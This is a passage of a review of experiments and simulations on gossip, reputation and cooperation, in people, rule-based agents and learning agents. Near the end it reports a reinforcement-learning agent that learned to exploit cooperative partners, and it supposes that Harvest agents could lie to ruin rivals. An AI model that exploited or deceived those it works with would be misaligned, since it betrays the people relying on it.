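In other rounds, the researchers chose which comments donors saw. When two were negative and one positive, 32% of donors helped. When one was negative and two positive, 71% did. Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that a single false comment has little effect as long as accurate ones outnumber it. That is true when the accurate comments agree with one another. When they are evenly split, a false comment determines the majority, and changing one comment out of three moved the rate of helping by 39 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the people who wrote the comments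 had no reason to lie, so the experiment tested how well gossip works despite misunderstandings rather than deliberate lies.

The students finished with a trust game, in which a sender can hand over some money, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Senders handed over more when they had read better comments about the receiver, though the comments explained only about 6% of the variation in the amounts. Students who had helped more often in the donation game also returned a larger share, so a reputation for helping was a useful guide here.

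### Does reputation hold free-riders in check?

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) combined a public goods game with a donation game so that players could penalise individual free-riders by withholding donations. Their 114 first-year students played in 19 groups of six. In public goods rounds, each player could put DM 2.50 into a pot, which the researchers doubled and divided among all six, so a contributor got back only about DM 0.83 of their own DM 2.50. In donation rounds, a donor could pay DM 2.50 to give someone DM 4, and a screen showed everyone what the recipient had done so far in both games.

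Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pot stayed high. The other nine groups began with eight public goods rounds in a row, and their contributions fell. In the alternating groups, donors were more likely to refuse a player who had contributed nothing in the round before, a penalty that fell only on the free-rider. The alternating groups also earned more from their first eight public goods rounds than the other nine.

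All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The researchers told about half of them that no more donation rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups fell. Contributions held up in the groups that still thought another donation round might come. Players evidently contributed partly because they expected somebody to act on their record.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, tested this more directly by giving each student two names. Only contributions under the first name appeared on the screen in later donation rounds. The students used different strategies under the two names. A general wish to help the group would not explain this difference, because the pot was worth the same to the group under either name.

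Players in both of these experiments saw accurate records, so nobody needed to gossip. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, replaced the public record with gossip. Their 216 participants, with an average age of 20, each played three versions of a public goods game for six rounds. In each round, they played in groups of four, each player had 10 points, and contributions to the pot were doubled. No two people met twice in the same game. In the gossip version, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the ostracism version, the people who received the notes could also vote to exclude someone before playing, and two votes excluded that person for the round.

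| Version | Average contribution in round 1, out of 10 | Total over six rounds, out of 60 | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Fell |
| Gossip with ostracism | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rose |

Gossip alone raised contributions by 70% but did not stop them from falling. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning about a free-rider may also make listeners contribute less, for fear that he will exploit them. With ostracism, listeners could exclude him instead. The total of 42.9 counts excluded players as contributing nothing, and players spent 15% of their rounds excluded. Those who played therefore contributed about 8.4 points out of 10.

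In the ostracism version, voters had never played with the person they were voting on, so they had little information besides the notes. They were more likely to exclude people with worse notes. Players used more than 80% of their chances to gossip by sending a note, although doing so brought them no direct reward.

However, under these rules players lost unusually little by ostracizing someone, far less than a Ju/'hoansi camp loses when it drives out a good hunter. When a group excluded someone, the researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 instead of 2, so each of the three remaining players still received half a point for every point in the pot, as they had when there were four. The others therefore lost nothing by excluding someone who would have contributed nothing, and 5 points each by excluding someone who would have contributed all 10.

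Even under these rules, the group lost the earnings of whoever it excluded. The ostracism version first produced the highest earnings per player in round 5, and the highest earnings per group in round 6, the last. Its earnings were still rising when the game ended, so a longer game would probably have made ostracism look more beneficial, and a shorter one would have made it look wasteful.

Ostracised players contributed 2.9 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before, whereas other players' contributions rose by only 0.3 over the same period. Part of that difference would have appeared anyway, because groups tended to exclude people after an unusually low contribution. Still, players who contributed less than half their points in round 1 raised their average contribution from 2.7 to 7.8 by round 6, so the free-riders changed their behaviour.

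People may also compete to be chosen. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, studied this with 160 students in Valencia. Groups of four played ten rounds, spent five minutes exchanging messages about other players, and then did both again in new groups. Two randomly chosen leaders then picked teams for one last game with a more generous pot. In half the sessions, the researchers paid only the team that contributed more in this last game, which gave leaders a strong reason to pick cooperators.

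Students in these competitive sessions contributed more from the beginning, and their contributions did not collapse towards the end. But in all the sessions, students could gossip and leaders picked the teams. The comparison therefore shows the effect of competition between teams, but not the effect of gossip or partner choice.

The messages are more informative, because the researchers could check them against what had happened. Senders began each message with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that", then said whether a named player cooperated. They reversed the truth in 22% of the "I know" messages and 39% of the "Someone told me" messages. This fits the suggestion by Sabater and colleagues that a liar does best to present slander as a rumour. But many of the "I know" messages were about people the sender had never played with. If those count as untruthful too, the gap narrows,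 with 62% of the "I know" messages truthful compared with 56% of the others.

Cooperators tended to be more honest. Across all sessions, a student who contributed 10 more points per round, out of a possible 50, sent about 4 or 5 more truthful messages per hundred. The link was clear only in the competitive sessions, where cooperators had the most to gain if leaders could tell them apart from free-riders. Giardini and colleagues argue that free-riders had the opposite interest, because a leader who can't trust any message can't tell which students to avoid.

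### Gossip compared with costly punishment

A group can contribute more and still end up poorer if its members spend their gains on fining one another, so contributions alone are a poor way to compare gossip with punishment. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) measured both contributions and earnings. In the experiment, 265 American adults, recruited online, played four rounds in groups of four, with new partners each time. Each player had 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed. Some players could send notes to a group member's next partners without spending points, some could spend 1 point to take 3 from another player, some could do both, and some could do neither.

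Players who could gossip contributed 7.4 points per round on average, compared with 6.4 for those who couldn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who could punish contributed 7.2, compared with 6.6 for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Punishment seemed to raise contributions only in the last two rounds, so players may have needed time to learn from it.

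The results for earnings were much clearer. The table gives average earnings over the four rounds, calculated from the averages and differences that Wu and colleagues report. Each player would have earned 40 points if nobody had contributed and 80 if everyone had contributed everything.

| What players could do | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither gossip nor punish | 63.3 |
| Punish only | 48.5 |
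| Gossip only | 66.7 |
| Both | 61.8 |

Players who could only punish ended up with about 15 points less than players who could do neither. Across the experiment, the slightly higher contributions under punishment should have added about 2.5 points to each player's earnings, but earnings fell by almost 10. Fines and the cost of imposing them therefore took about 12 points from each player.

The chance to gossip raised earnings by 8.4 points on average, but the effect depended on whether players could also punish. It added 13.3 points when they could and only 3.4 when they couldn't, which is about the size of the uncertainty in these comparisons. Most of the benefit came from limiting the damage that punishment did, and people punished less when they could gossip instead. The experiment is strong evidence that people lose less by gossiping than by punishing, but weaker evidence that gossip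 makes them richer than they would be with neither.

The players then played a trust game with no gossip or punishment. Those who had earlier been able to gossip sent their partner 7.9 points out of 10, compared with 6.4 for those who hadn't. They also returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. The earlier chance to punish had no detectable effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that gossip encourages people to aim for the long-term benefits of cooperation, but acknowledge that any kind of communication might have helped. One player wrote that someone who contributed only half was "probably kind of a jerk", and people who read a note like that also learn how much the group expects of them.

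The design favoured gossip in some ways. The notes were free, whereas in real life someone who gossips may risk a quarrel with the target. The game was also short, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which punishment became more worthwhile in longer games. Many people also failed to log in or dropped out, and the experimenters replaced them, following a fixed strategy.

Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski ran a longer experiment in which people could choose the rules. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), groups of eight students in Erfurt played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, they chose between a group where they could build a reputation and one where they could also punish. In a second experiment, the choice was between a group with punishment alone and a group with neither.

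About 70% of the students in each experiment first chose the group without punishment. In the first experiment, more and more later moved to the group that combined punishment with reputation, where contributions became the highest. Its members spent about two-thirds less on punishment than people who could punish but had no reputation system. They rarely punished, but they punished free-riders more severely when they did.

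The students chose their own groups, so some of this difference may come from who joined. If cooperative people preferred the combined group, contributions there would have been high under any rules. But people did not keep choosing the group with reputation alone, even though it spared them the cost of punishing. This is consistent with the result of Wu and colleagues, whose players had only four rounds to recover what they spent on fines. Over 20 rounds, a group may profit from a threat it seldom has to carry out, although somebody must still pay to punish the worst offenders.

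### When gossip fails to help

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* mainly describes a simulation, but it also makes an important criticism of experiments with people. Most experimenters compare gossip with a game in which players know nothing about one another. Any improvement in cooperation could then come from having any reputation at all, and accurate records might have improved it more. The criticism applies to the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The two experiments by Sommerfeld and his colleagues do compare gossip with records. Donors used gossip less than records in the first experiment and more in the second.

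The effect of lying depends partly on why people lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* describes trust games by Miguel Fonseca and Kim Peters in which a player's last partner could send a message to their next partner. Cooperation fell when the experimenters distorted the messages, but it rose when participants told their own lies, because most of the liars were exaggerating to punish a free-rider or to help the recipient. Competition between players doubled the number of lies but, as Giardini and colleagues report, had no notable effect on trust.

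These results suggest that people can tolerate a good deal of inaccurate gossip as long as most speakers share the listener's interests. Two experiments in Budapest gave participants a selfish reason to lie, and cooperation did not last in either.

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021), 234 students played in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 1,500 forints, and if both refused, each earned 500. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 2,000. After five rounds, the students could also send one another happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and give everyone a private trust score from 0 to 100. A student whose average score was higher than that of five assigned rivals earned a bonus, and a student whose score was lower paid a penalty. This gave students a reason to make their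 rivals look bad, and they did send more negative messages about them.

Cooperation rose from 39% to 52% when the students first got the chance to gossip, then fell to 30% by the last round. The researchers tried two remedies that theorists expect to keep gossip honest. In some sessions, a listener could cross-check gossip by asking a second person about the same player. In others, the listener could send gossip back to the speaker, which might create a bond between them. Cooperation averaged 31% with cross-checking, 40% with return gossip, and 42% with neither.

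This result counts against Takács's own theory, which relies on cross-checking to explain how talk stays honest. But the comparison put cross-checking at a disadvantage, because students in the ordinary sessions could use their second message to discuss somebody new, while cross-checkers learned more about one player and nothing about another. Cross-checkers also sent fewer messages, using 74% of their opportunities compared with 95% in the ordinary sessions. In terms of the models, cross-checking may reduce the share of false reports, but here it also reduced the number of players people had heard about.

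Cross-checking prevented unfair gossip about rivals when the bonus was small, but not when it was ten times larger. Students may lie if they stand to gain enough, even when they know the listener can ask somebody else.

The larger bonus nevertheless raised cooperation to 44%, compared with 32% under the smaller one. Samu and Takács attribute the difference to competition, but students may have cooperated more because a good reputation earned them more money. Cooperating in one game cost a student 500 forints. Under the smaller bonus, a lead of 100 points over one's rivals, the largest possible, was worth only 200 forints a round. Under the larger bonus, a lead of 25 points was enough to repay the cost in a single round.

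An earlier experiment separated these two explanations. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, varied whether players had a limited number of reputation points to give and whether those points were worth money. Gossip raised cooperation by a statistically significant amount, from 21% to 33%, only when points were both scarce and worth money. In all four versions, cooperation later fell back to its starting level or below.

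The way players judged one another may have been part of the trouble. When a well-regarded player refused to cooperate with a badly regarded one, others still thought fairly well of him, but they lowered his score. This is closer to image scoring than to standing. Players also sent more negative messages about people with high scores when points were scarce and worth money.

Players in the Budapest experiments could not choose their partners, so they could respond to one they distrusted only by refusing to cooperate. In the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, players could ostracize someone and keep contributing to everyone who remained. This may help explain why contributions rose there, although those players also had no reason to lie and played far fewer rounds.

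### Small groups of people who already gossip

Most participants in these experiments were European or American students, and no session had more than 24 players, fewer people than lived in many Ju/'hoansi camps. Experimenters can make players meet partners they know nothing about, as people do in a large community, by moving players between groups and hiding what happened elsewhere. They can't reproduce the slow spread of a story through hundreds of people, or the years that villagers live with a bad reputation.

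The experiments are also a weak test of whether reputation in larger groups depends on language. Participants in Budapest gossiped by choosing among three faces, and those in Valencia filled in ready-made sentences. This was enough to pass on a reputation because the computer handled much of what people would otherwise need language for, by identifying the absent person and delivering the message to someone who was about to meet him.

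Like the field studies, the experiments can't show how gossip and language began. In the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, players who knew that others could gossip about them contributed more in the first round, before anyone had written a note. They already cared about their reputation when they arrived, and researchers can't recruit people who have never had reason to learn that concern.

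## Simulated societies of programmed and learning agents

Simulated agents take their own reputation into account only if they are programmed to or learn to. Researchers can therefore start with a society that has no gossip, add gossip, and see what changes.

### Social order without a central authority

In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published a simulation comparing agents that followed a norm against aggression with agents that didn't. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) added reputation to the simulation to see whether agents would then lose less by following the norm.

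The Rome group took much of its account of reputation from anthropology. Its members cite Dunbar for the idea that gossip has regulated human societies from the beginning, and Max Gluckman for the idea that it binds a group together and marks off outsiders. They took from Christopher Boehm the idea that group members can share the work of controlling one another. This appealed to researchers who wanted to explain how a society keeps order without police or a ruler. Punishment was an unsatisfactory answer because the burden falls on whoever punishes. Giardini and Paolucci (2017) proposed that gossip reduces the burden of social control without reducing its benefits.

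Di Tosto's thesis, *Cooperation Through Communication* (2009), written with the group's support, explains why the same theory might apply to software. Early humans in growing settlements had to deal with strangers, as users of online markets do now, and Di Tosto notes that websites have adopted solutions much like those that evolved in human societies. This argument depends on the two problems being similar, not on how language evolved.

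The group's own contribution was a theory of the agent that judges others. Squazzoni explains, in a review of Conte and Paolucci's *Reputation in Artificial Societies* (2002), that game theorists had concentrated on the agent that has a reputation and largely ignored the agents that create and spread it. The book also suggests an answer to Dessalles's question of why agents give information away. An agent usually gives up less by sharing information than by giving material help, and one with no food to spare can still pass on a warning. Agents can therefore return information more often than material help, and have less to gain by cheating.

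### Four roles, and how a gossiper keeps its autonomy

In their 2017 chapter, Giardini and colleagues distinguish four roles. An evaluator judges a target by how well the target serves a beneficiary's interests, and a gossiper passes the judgement on. Under a rule against murder, everyone is evaluator, target and beneficiary at once. For children's television, the children are the beneficiaries, the adults who look after them are the evaluators, and the writers and broadcasters are the targets.

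The Rome group's claim about autonomy depends on agents being able to repeat an evaluation without accepting it. Suppose a software agent hears that a seller cheats. If its program makes it adopt every opinion it hears, other agents are in effect choosing its partners. If it ignores hearsay, it has to find out by losing money. The group's agents can instead store the remark as something others say, then decide separately whether to believe it and whether to repeat it. An agent can warn others about the seller before making up its own mind, and can still buy from him.

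Both decisions also affect the whole group. Giardini and colleagues describe a 2008 simulation by Isaac Pinyol and others in which agents passed on only their own evaluations, and information soon stopped circulating.

### Sim-Norm

The group first applied the theory in Sim-Norm, a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid with food scattered at random. Agents gain strength by eating and lose it by moving and fighting. Eating takes time, and agents can be attacked only while eating. Each item of food belongs to whichever agents were closest when it appeared, and the norm forbids attacking an agent that is eating its own food.

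Agents follow one of three strategies. Blind agents attack any eater if they have no better option. Strategic agents attack only eaters that are no stronger than they are. Normative agents follow the norm.

In *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, Hales (2002) rebuilt the model with 50 agents and 25 items of food. Eating an item adds 20 units of strength, a step uses 1, and each side loses 4 in an attack. A thief that eats what it stole gains 16 units, while its victim ends up 24 worse off than if it had not been attacked, so the population loses 8 units per theft.

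Populations do best when everyone follows the norm. In the original runs, average strength reached 5,585 when all agents were normative, 4,727 when all were strategic and 4,287 when all were blind. Strength was also far more equal among the normative agents.

Problems arise when half the population is strategic, because these agents cheat: they gain from the norm-followers' restraint without showing any themselves. The researchers gave the norm-followers two kinds of help. First, each could form a private image of other agents by remembering which ones had attacked it while it was eating its own food, and could stop applying the norm to them. Second, norm-followers that met on the grid could pool their lists of cheats, ignoring any neighbour they had already listed. The table shows the average strength of each half of the population.

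| What norm-followers know about cheats | Cheats, original | Norm-followers, original | Cheats, Hales | Norm-followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| What they have experienced | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| What they and others have experienced | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

Norm-followers with private images still did far worse than the cheats. Judging by the original figures, as Hales lists them, the images seem to have helped a good deal, but Giardini and colleagues report no significant advantage and Hales found hardly any in his own runs. Norm-followers stayed behind because each had to be attacked by every cheat before it could recognise them all. With 25 of each, that takes 625 attacks, compared with 25 if news spread instantly.

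Sharing information nearly closed the gap between norm-followers and cheats, and Castelfranchi and colleagues concluded that gossip may be important in enabling norm-followers to compete. In Hales's model, as in Saam and Harrer's *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (1999), agents act one at a time rather than simultaneously. Sharing still had an effect with this change, though the gap stayed wider.

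But sharing information did not benefit the population as a whole. In Hales's runs, it made the norm-followers 1,010 units stronger and the cheats 1,012 units weaker. Total aggression also rose slightly, although the norm was meant to reduce it. Cheats attacked less, 2,890 times compared with 3,733, but norm-followers attacked far more, 1,489 times compared with 379.

This happened because agents in Sim-Norm learn from gossip whom they may attack. A donor in the donation game saves money by refusing a free-rider, whereas a norm-follower here loses 4 units each time it retaliates. Sim-Norm is therefore better evidence that gossip can guide this kind of punishment than that it can replace it. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that attacking only weaker cheats worked best when the two halves of the population were equal, and that attacking every known cheat worked better when they were unequal.

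The norm-followers also never overtook the cheats, so if agents copied whoever was strongest, cheating would still spread. Squazzoni describes a later version in which agents reproduced. Norm-followers had more offspring than cheats only when the offspring inherited their parents' knowledge of who the cheats were. Without that inheritance, each generation again took losses while learning who the cheats were.

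### When reputations are wrong

Until then, the gossip in Sim-Norm had been incomplete but never false. Conte and Paolucci then made it unreliable by letting norm-followers also record which agents seemed to respect the norm. A strong neighbour that left an eater alone might gain a good reputation, even if it was a cheat that held back only because attacking was unprofitable. They also added random errors to the lists that agents copied from each other.

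Undeserved good reputations gave the cheats a large advantage, while undeserved bad ones did the norm-followers little harm. Giardini and colleagues report that once cheats bluffed and over-optimistic errors spread, the whole benefit of reputation disappeared. Conte and Paolucci concluded from this that agents should repeat bad news even when it is doubtful, but good news only when it is certain.

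Relying on reputation can be dangerous when it attaches to whole groups. Hales gave each agent a visible group label, like a colour, and had norm-followers judge groups rather than individuals, so one attack by a red agent permanently damaged the reputation of every red agent. With ten groups of five, and all members of each group behaving alike, norm-followers finally beat the cheats, by 4,370 to 3,906, because one bad experience was enough to identify five cheats. With one group of 25 norm-followers and another of 25 cheats, norm-followers won by 4,559 to 3,730.

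Hales then swapped one agent from each group, and the norm-followers lost their lead, scoring 3,993 to the cheats' 4,146. The one cheat among the norm-followers gave its 24 companions a bad reputation. When other norm-followers treated them as cheats, the victims concluded that their attackers' group was bad too. Soon everyone had a bad reputation and nobody applied the norm. The norm-followers were still slightly stronger than when they had tracked cheats one by one, but only because they had stopped following the norm.

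False accusations did little harm in Conte and Paolucci's model but severe damage in Hales's, because in Hales's model an accusation extended to everyone with the same label, no later good behaviour could remove it, and an innocent agent that suffered for it spread an accusation of its own. A designer who wants agents to repeat doubtful warnings needs to prevent at least some of these effects, for example by letting bad reputations expire.

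### Judging the speaker as well as the story

The Rome group's later systems deal with false information by having agents evaluate their informants. In Repage, the partner-choice program introduced earlier, an agent keeps separate images of others as sellers and as informants. Giardini and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who hears from one informant that a seller is very good. The buyer doesn't know the informant, so he asks other agents about him and gets three good opinions and three bad ones. Still undecided, he makes a small purchase, which goes well. This improves his image of the seller, the informant and the three agents who vouched for the informant, and damages his image of the three who spoke badly of the informant.

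Repage also allows for vague opinions. People don't describe Jane as "0.234 good", so it stores an evaluation as a set of weights that add up to one. An agent can then be mostly sure that Jane is good and partly inclined to think she is very good. The scheme's weakness is that one lucky purchase changes the standing of seven agents besides the seller. If a dishonest seller deals fairly in small sales and cheats in large ones, the buyer will trust the wrong informants as well as the seller.

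SOCRATE, a simulation of an industrial district, compares image with reputation. Its firms form three layers: leading firms that sell the final product, their suppliers, and the suppliers of raw material. Each firm looks for suppliers of above-average quality by trying them or by asking other firms in its own layer, but not both at once. Some firms lie. In one version, firms give evaluations as their own opinions, so a firm that is misled can retaliate. In the other, firms report what others say without naming a source.

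Product quality was higher with unsourced reputation than with image, for the same share of lying firms. The district also made higher profits with reputation when firms had to compete harder for good suppliers. We might expect the opposite if fear of exposure makes liars tell the truth. Retaliation may have done more harm than good by giving misled firms a reason to mislead others in turn. But the researchers fixed the share of liars in advance, so anonymity could not lead honest firms to start lying. It might do so in a real market, and SOCRATE does not measure how many firms would change.

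*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) examines how listeners should treat a gossiper whose motives they suspect. In its simulation, 200 agents meet in random pairs for 10,000 rounds and start out cooperating about half the time. After each meeting, they tell their partner about two agents they met recently. In some runs all gossip is true, and in others agents always claim that the target of their gossip refused to cooperate. Listeners guess whether a gossiper is honest or malicious, with a fixed chance of guessing right.

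| How listeners treat a gossiper | If all gossip is true | If all gossip is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | Cooperation stays near its starting level | Cooperation collapses |
| Cooperate more with gossipers who seem honest and less with those who seem malicious | Rises to 100% if listeners mostly guess right, collapses if they mostly guess wrong | Collapses, unless listeners always guess wrong, when it settles near 35% |
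| Give less weight to reports from gossipers who seem malicious, but cooperate with them as before | Stays near its starting level | Stays near its starting level if listeners always guess right, collapses if they take the gossip for honest |

The study recommends rewarding gossipers who seem honest by cooperating with them, and ignoring those who seem malicious without shunning them. The second recommendation is sensible, because an agent can be a poor source of gossip but a good partner. The first depends on how the model scores behaviour. Refusing to cooperate lowers an agent's standing with its partner by 0.5, while each piece of gossip that seems honest raises it by 0.5. An agent that refuses once and then passes on two pieces of gossip that seem honest therefore gains 0.5 overall. Cooperation rises to 100% because listeners reward honest gossip so generously, and a free-rider who always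 told the truth would be rewarded too.

### Leaving bad groups

In a 2014 simulation of a public goods game, Giardini and colleagues mixed gossipers with other kinds of agents and tested three ways of acting on gossip about group members. Under "refuse", gossipers contribute nothing if they believe most of their group are free-riders. Under "compare", they look at other groups and move to a better one. Under "leader", a randomly chosen agent picks the members of its group, using gossip if it is a gossiper. The gossip is private, so it can be repetitive or unreliable.

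Cooperation was higher when agents could compare groups and leave. In groups of 25, this also gave gossipers the highest scores. Refusing to contribute is a weaker response because it hurts the other contributors and because the threshold for refusing is lenient. In a group of 25, gossipers keep contributing with as many as 12 free-riders present. Wei and colleagues found that in groups of three, by contrast, contributors had to stop as soon as one of their two partners was bad.

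When gossipers could also punish, cooperation in large groups rose to its maximum whichever of the three strategies they used. Similarly, in the Erfurt experiment, the group that combined reputation with punishment ended up contributing most. The simulation result slightly weakens Giardini and Paolucci's hope that gossip could provide social control with less sacrifice, since gossip alone did not raise cooperation as much.

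Reputation generally works less well in large groups. Giardini and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Suzuki and Akiyama in which cooperation emerged in groups of four but became less frequent as groups grew, because agents knew fewer of the reputations they needed. As an illustration, if an agent has an 80% chance of knowing any one partner's reputation, it knows the reputations of all three partners in a group of four 51% of the time, but those of all 19 partners in a group of 20 only 1.4% of the time.

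Partner choice can make up for this. In a 2016 simulation by Daniele Vilone and others, agents belonged to several overlapping groups and chose partners by reputation. Full cooperation developed within ten generations, even in groups of 20. Giardini and colleagues report that another study reproduced the result with private gossip and transmission errors. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* cites that same study as finding that errors made free-riders harder to identify and reduced the benefit of gossip. The two descriptions are compatible if cooperation survived the errors but at a lower level.

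### What a working simulation proves

If norm-followers in Sim-Norm catch up with cheats once they share information, then the rules of Sim-Norm are sufficient for that result, and anyone can check this by running the program. This is an advantage over a verbal theory such as Takács's feedback loop, whose reasoning might contain an unnoticed gap.

A successful run shows that the rules are sufficient to produce a result, but not that they are necessary, since other rules might produce the same result. It also doesn't show that people or deployed software follow them. Hales urges caution in applying his results to human societies because he didn't check his assumptions against any real one. Showing that rules are sufficient is more useful to an engineer, who can write them into the agents, than to a historian, who has to find out which rules early humans followed.

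A simulation of Dunbar's hypothesis shows that results can depend heavily on the assumptions. In *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Gossip and the Evolution of Language* (Slingerland, Mulder and colleagues, 2009), each agent inherits a probability of gossiping rather than grooming when it has the chance to socialise. Grooming involves two agents and gossip two to four. Each event has four onlookers, who remember it, and in each conversation one agent shares ten of its memories with the rest. After 30 rounds, the most successful 5% of agents have two offspring each, the least successful 5% have none and the others have one.

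An agent's success is the strength of its bonds multiplied by the square of the number of events it knows about. Grooming adds 5 to the strength of its bonds, and a conversation adds 4 divided by the number of other participants. After about 200 generations, agents in small groups rarely gossiped, while those in groups of more than 150 chose gossip about 70% of the time.

Slingerland and colleagues attribute the result to how quickly news becomes stale. At least six agents know about any event from the start: two participants and four onlookers. Six agents make up 60% of a group of ten, which leaves few agents left to tell, but under 4% of a group of 160.

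The researchers present this as support for Dunbar, but it supports only part of his argument. He held that talking saves time because a speaker can bond with several listeners at once. In this model, an agent gains 4/3 from a conversation of four and 5 from grooming, so gossip is always the worse way to bond. Gossip spreads in large groups only because of the information it carries, which the researchers chose to reward by its square. That fits Dunbar's second suggestion, that language lets people learn about events they didn't see. The model doesn't address free-riders, since its agents never cheat or judge one another, and it can't explain how language began, because every agent can already talk.

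Agents also gossip less when there are more onlookers, and they would have no reason to gossip if everyone saw everything. The figure of four was the researchers' own estimate.

However, Kouwenhoven (2020), in *Self-Domestication and the Social Brain Hypothesis*, had to rebuild the model from its published description and got similar results, so the basic result does not depend on one team's code. He then let agents join and leave groups, starting with 100 agents in 20 groups. Under selection for bonds and information, a few groups grew large and most of the others died out. Agents in large groups came to prefer their own members, while those in small groups sought contact with outsiders. Larger groups thus formed without the growing danger from predators that the original study, following Dunbar, had assumed.

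### Can agents learn to care about reputation?

The agents described so far follow rules that a programmer wrote or that selection chose from a short list. Even in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, where gossiping spread through the population, the researchers had supplied the strategies that respond to it. Reinforcement learning gives agents more freedom. They try out actions and gradually change their behaviour to get more reward. If such agents learned to cooperate through reputation without help, designers would have to build in much less.

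The evidence so far is discouraging. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and others in which learning agents played the donation game with public reputation labels. Cooperation arose only when the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of steps between a gift and its return. The donor gives something up immediately but benefits only after the recipient reports the gift, the report changes the donor's reputation, and someone else gives in response. Most learning algorithms have to separate this effect from everything else that happened in the meantime, and they usually end up acting the same way toward every partner.

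The method that Lin and colleagues propose follows the route step by step. From public records, the learner builds a model of how each of the other agents gives and gossips. It then calculates how a slightly larger gift would change the report, how the report would change its reputation, and how that would change what others give. Multiplying these effects, and adding them up over later encounters, yields a number *k*, the extra help that comes back for each extra unit given. A larger gift pays if

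*bk* > *c*

This has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's condition, with *k* in place of *q*. It also suggests why cooperation fails to start from nothing. If nobody yet pays attention to reputation, one of the effects is zero and so is *k*. Agents then gain nothing by earning a good name and have no good names to pay attention to.

In the main test, the learner faced agents that never gave and agents that gave more when both their own reputation and their partner's were good. It had to learn whom to help and what to report. It earned 99% of the payoff of full cooperation, while the standard algorithms gave almost nothing. The method also scaled well, since a learner facing others that used stern judging earned 93% to 95% of the reference payoff with 5 to 30 agents.

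The learner's gossip was less robust. When no two agents met more than once, so only indirect reciprocity was possible, the payoff fell to 79% and the learner began to give everyone the same report. This is unsurprising given Zhu and colleagues' analysis of public reports, because a recipient who will never meet the donor again gains almost nothing by reporting accurately.

These results show that one learner can fit into a society that already runs on reputation, but not that a group of learners could create such a society, since all the other agents followed fixed rules. A learner that understands reputation also may still not cooperate. In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player earns most by defecting against a cooperator, the learner learned that it could profit by exploiting partners in good standing.

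*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) trained whole populations together. In its first game, 15 agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five for 1,000 rounds. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one cooperates, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 3. Agents form opinions of those they play with and average them with the opinions of neighbours within a distance that the researchers can vary. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation, but learned to defect without it.

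The difference is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers added each agent's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its payoff in every round. If everyone else cooperates, an agent that always cooperates ends up with 2 + 1 = 3 per round, and one that always defects with 3 − 1 = 2. So cooperating is better even if no other agent ever responds to reputation. If everyone else defects, a cooperator gets 0 + 1 = 1. A defector with no record also gets 1, because the assessment rule ignores defection against a defector. An agent therefore loses nothing by cooperating even at the start, which removes the obstacle that the learners in the 2021 study failed to overcome.

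The second game, Harvest, is closer to a real shared resource. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain and not at all once a patch is bare. Agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. An agent loses standing if observers see it take one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. It gains standing by leaving such an apple alone.

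Agents without reputation stripped the patches and ended up with about 50 apples each. Agents with reputation collected more than 110, even when they shared no opinions, so most of the improvement did not come from gossip. Even the agents that shared no opinions were not relying only on what they had seen, because the program used the average of the whole population's opinions, in effect a central score, to calculate each agent's reward.

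Gossip had a smaller, mixed effect. When opinions reached everyone, agents collected the most apples and aimed the beam most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but they shared the apples least equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation everywhere was repeatedly put out of play and had little chance to recover. When opinions travelled only a short distance, agents kept most of these gains without sharing less equally. Among the Ju/'hoansi, too, an offender could usually stay in camp because some people did not join in the criticism.

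Wu and Silva assumed that agents report their opinions truthfully, but agents in Harvest would have a good reason to lie. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty and leaves more apples for everyone else. An agent that could lie might therefore ruin a rival's reputation and then remove the rival from play without harming its own reputation.

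## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in Harvest had no incentive to protect their reputations until Wu and Silva added reputation to the reward. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to act and communicate. It can usually predict from the start how others will treat someone who never returns a favour, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people praise, accuse, forgive and shun one another.

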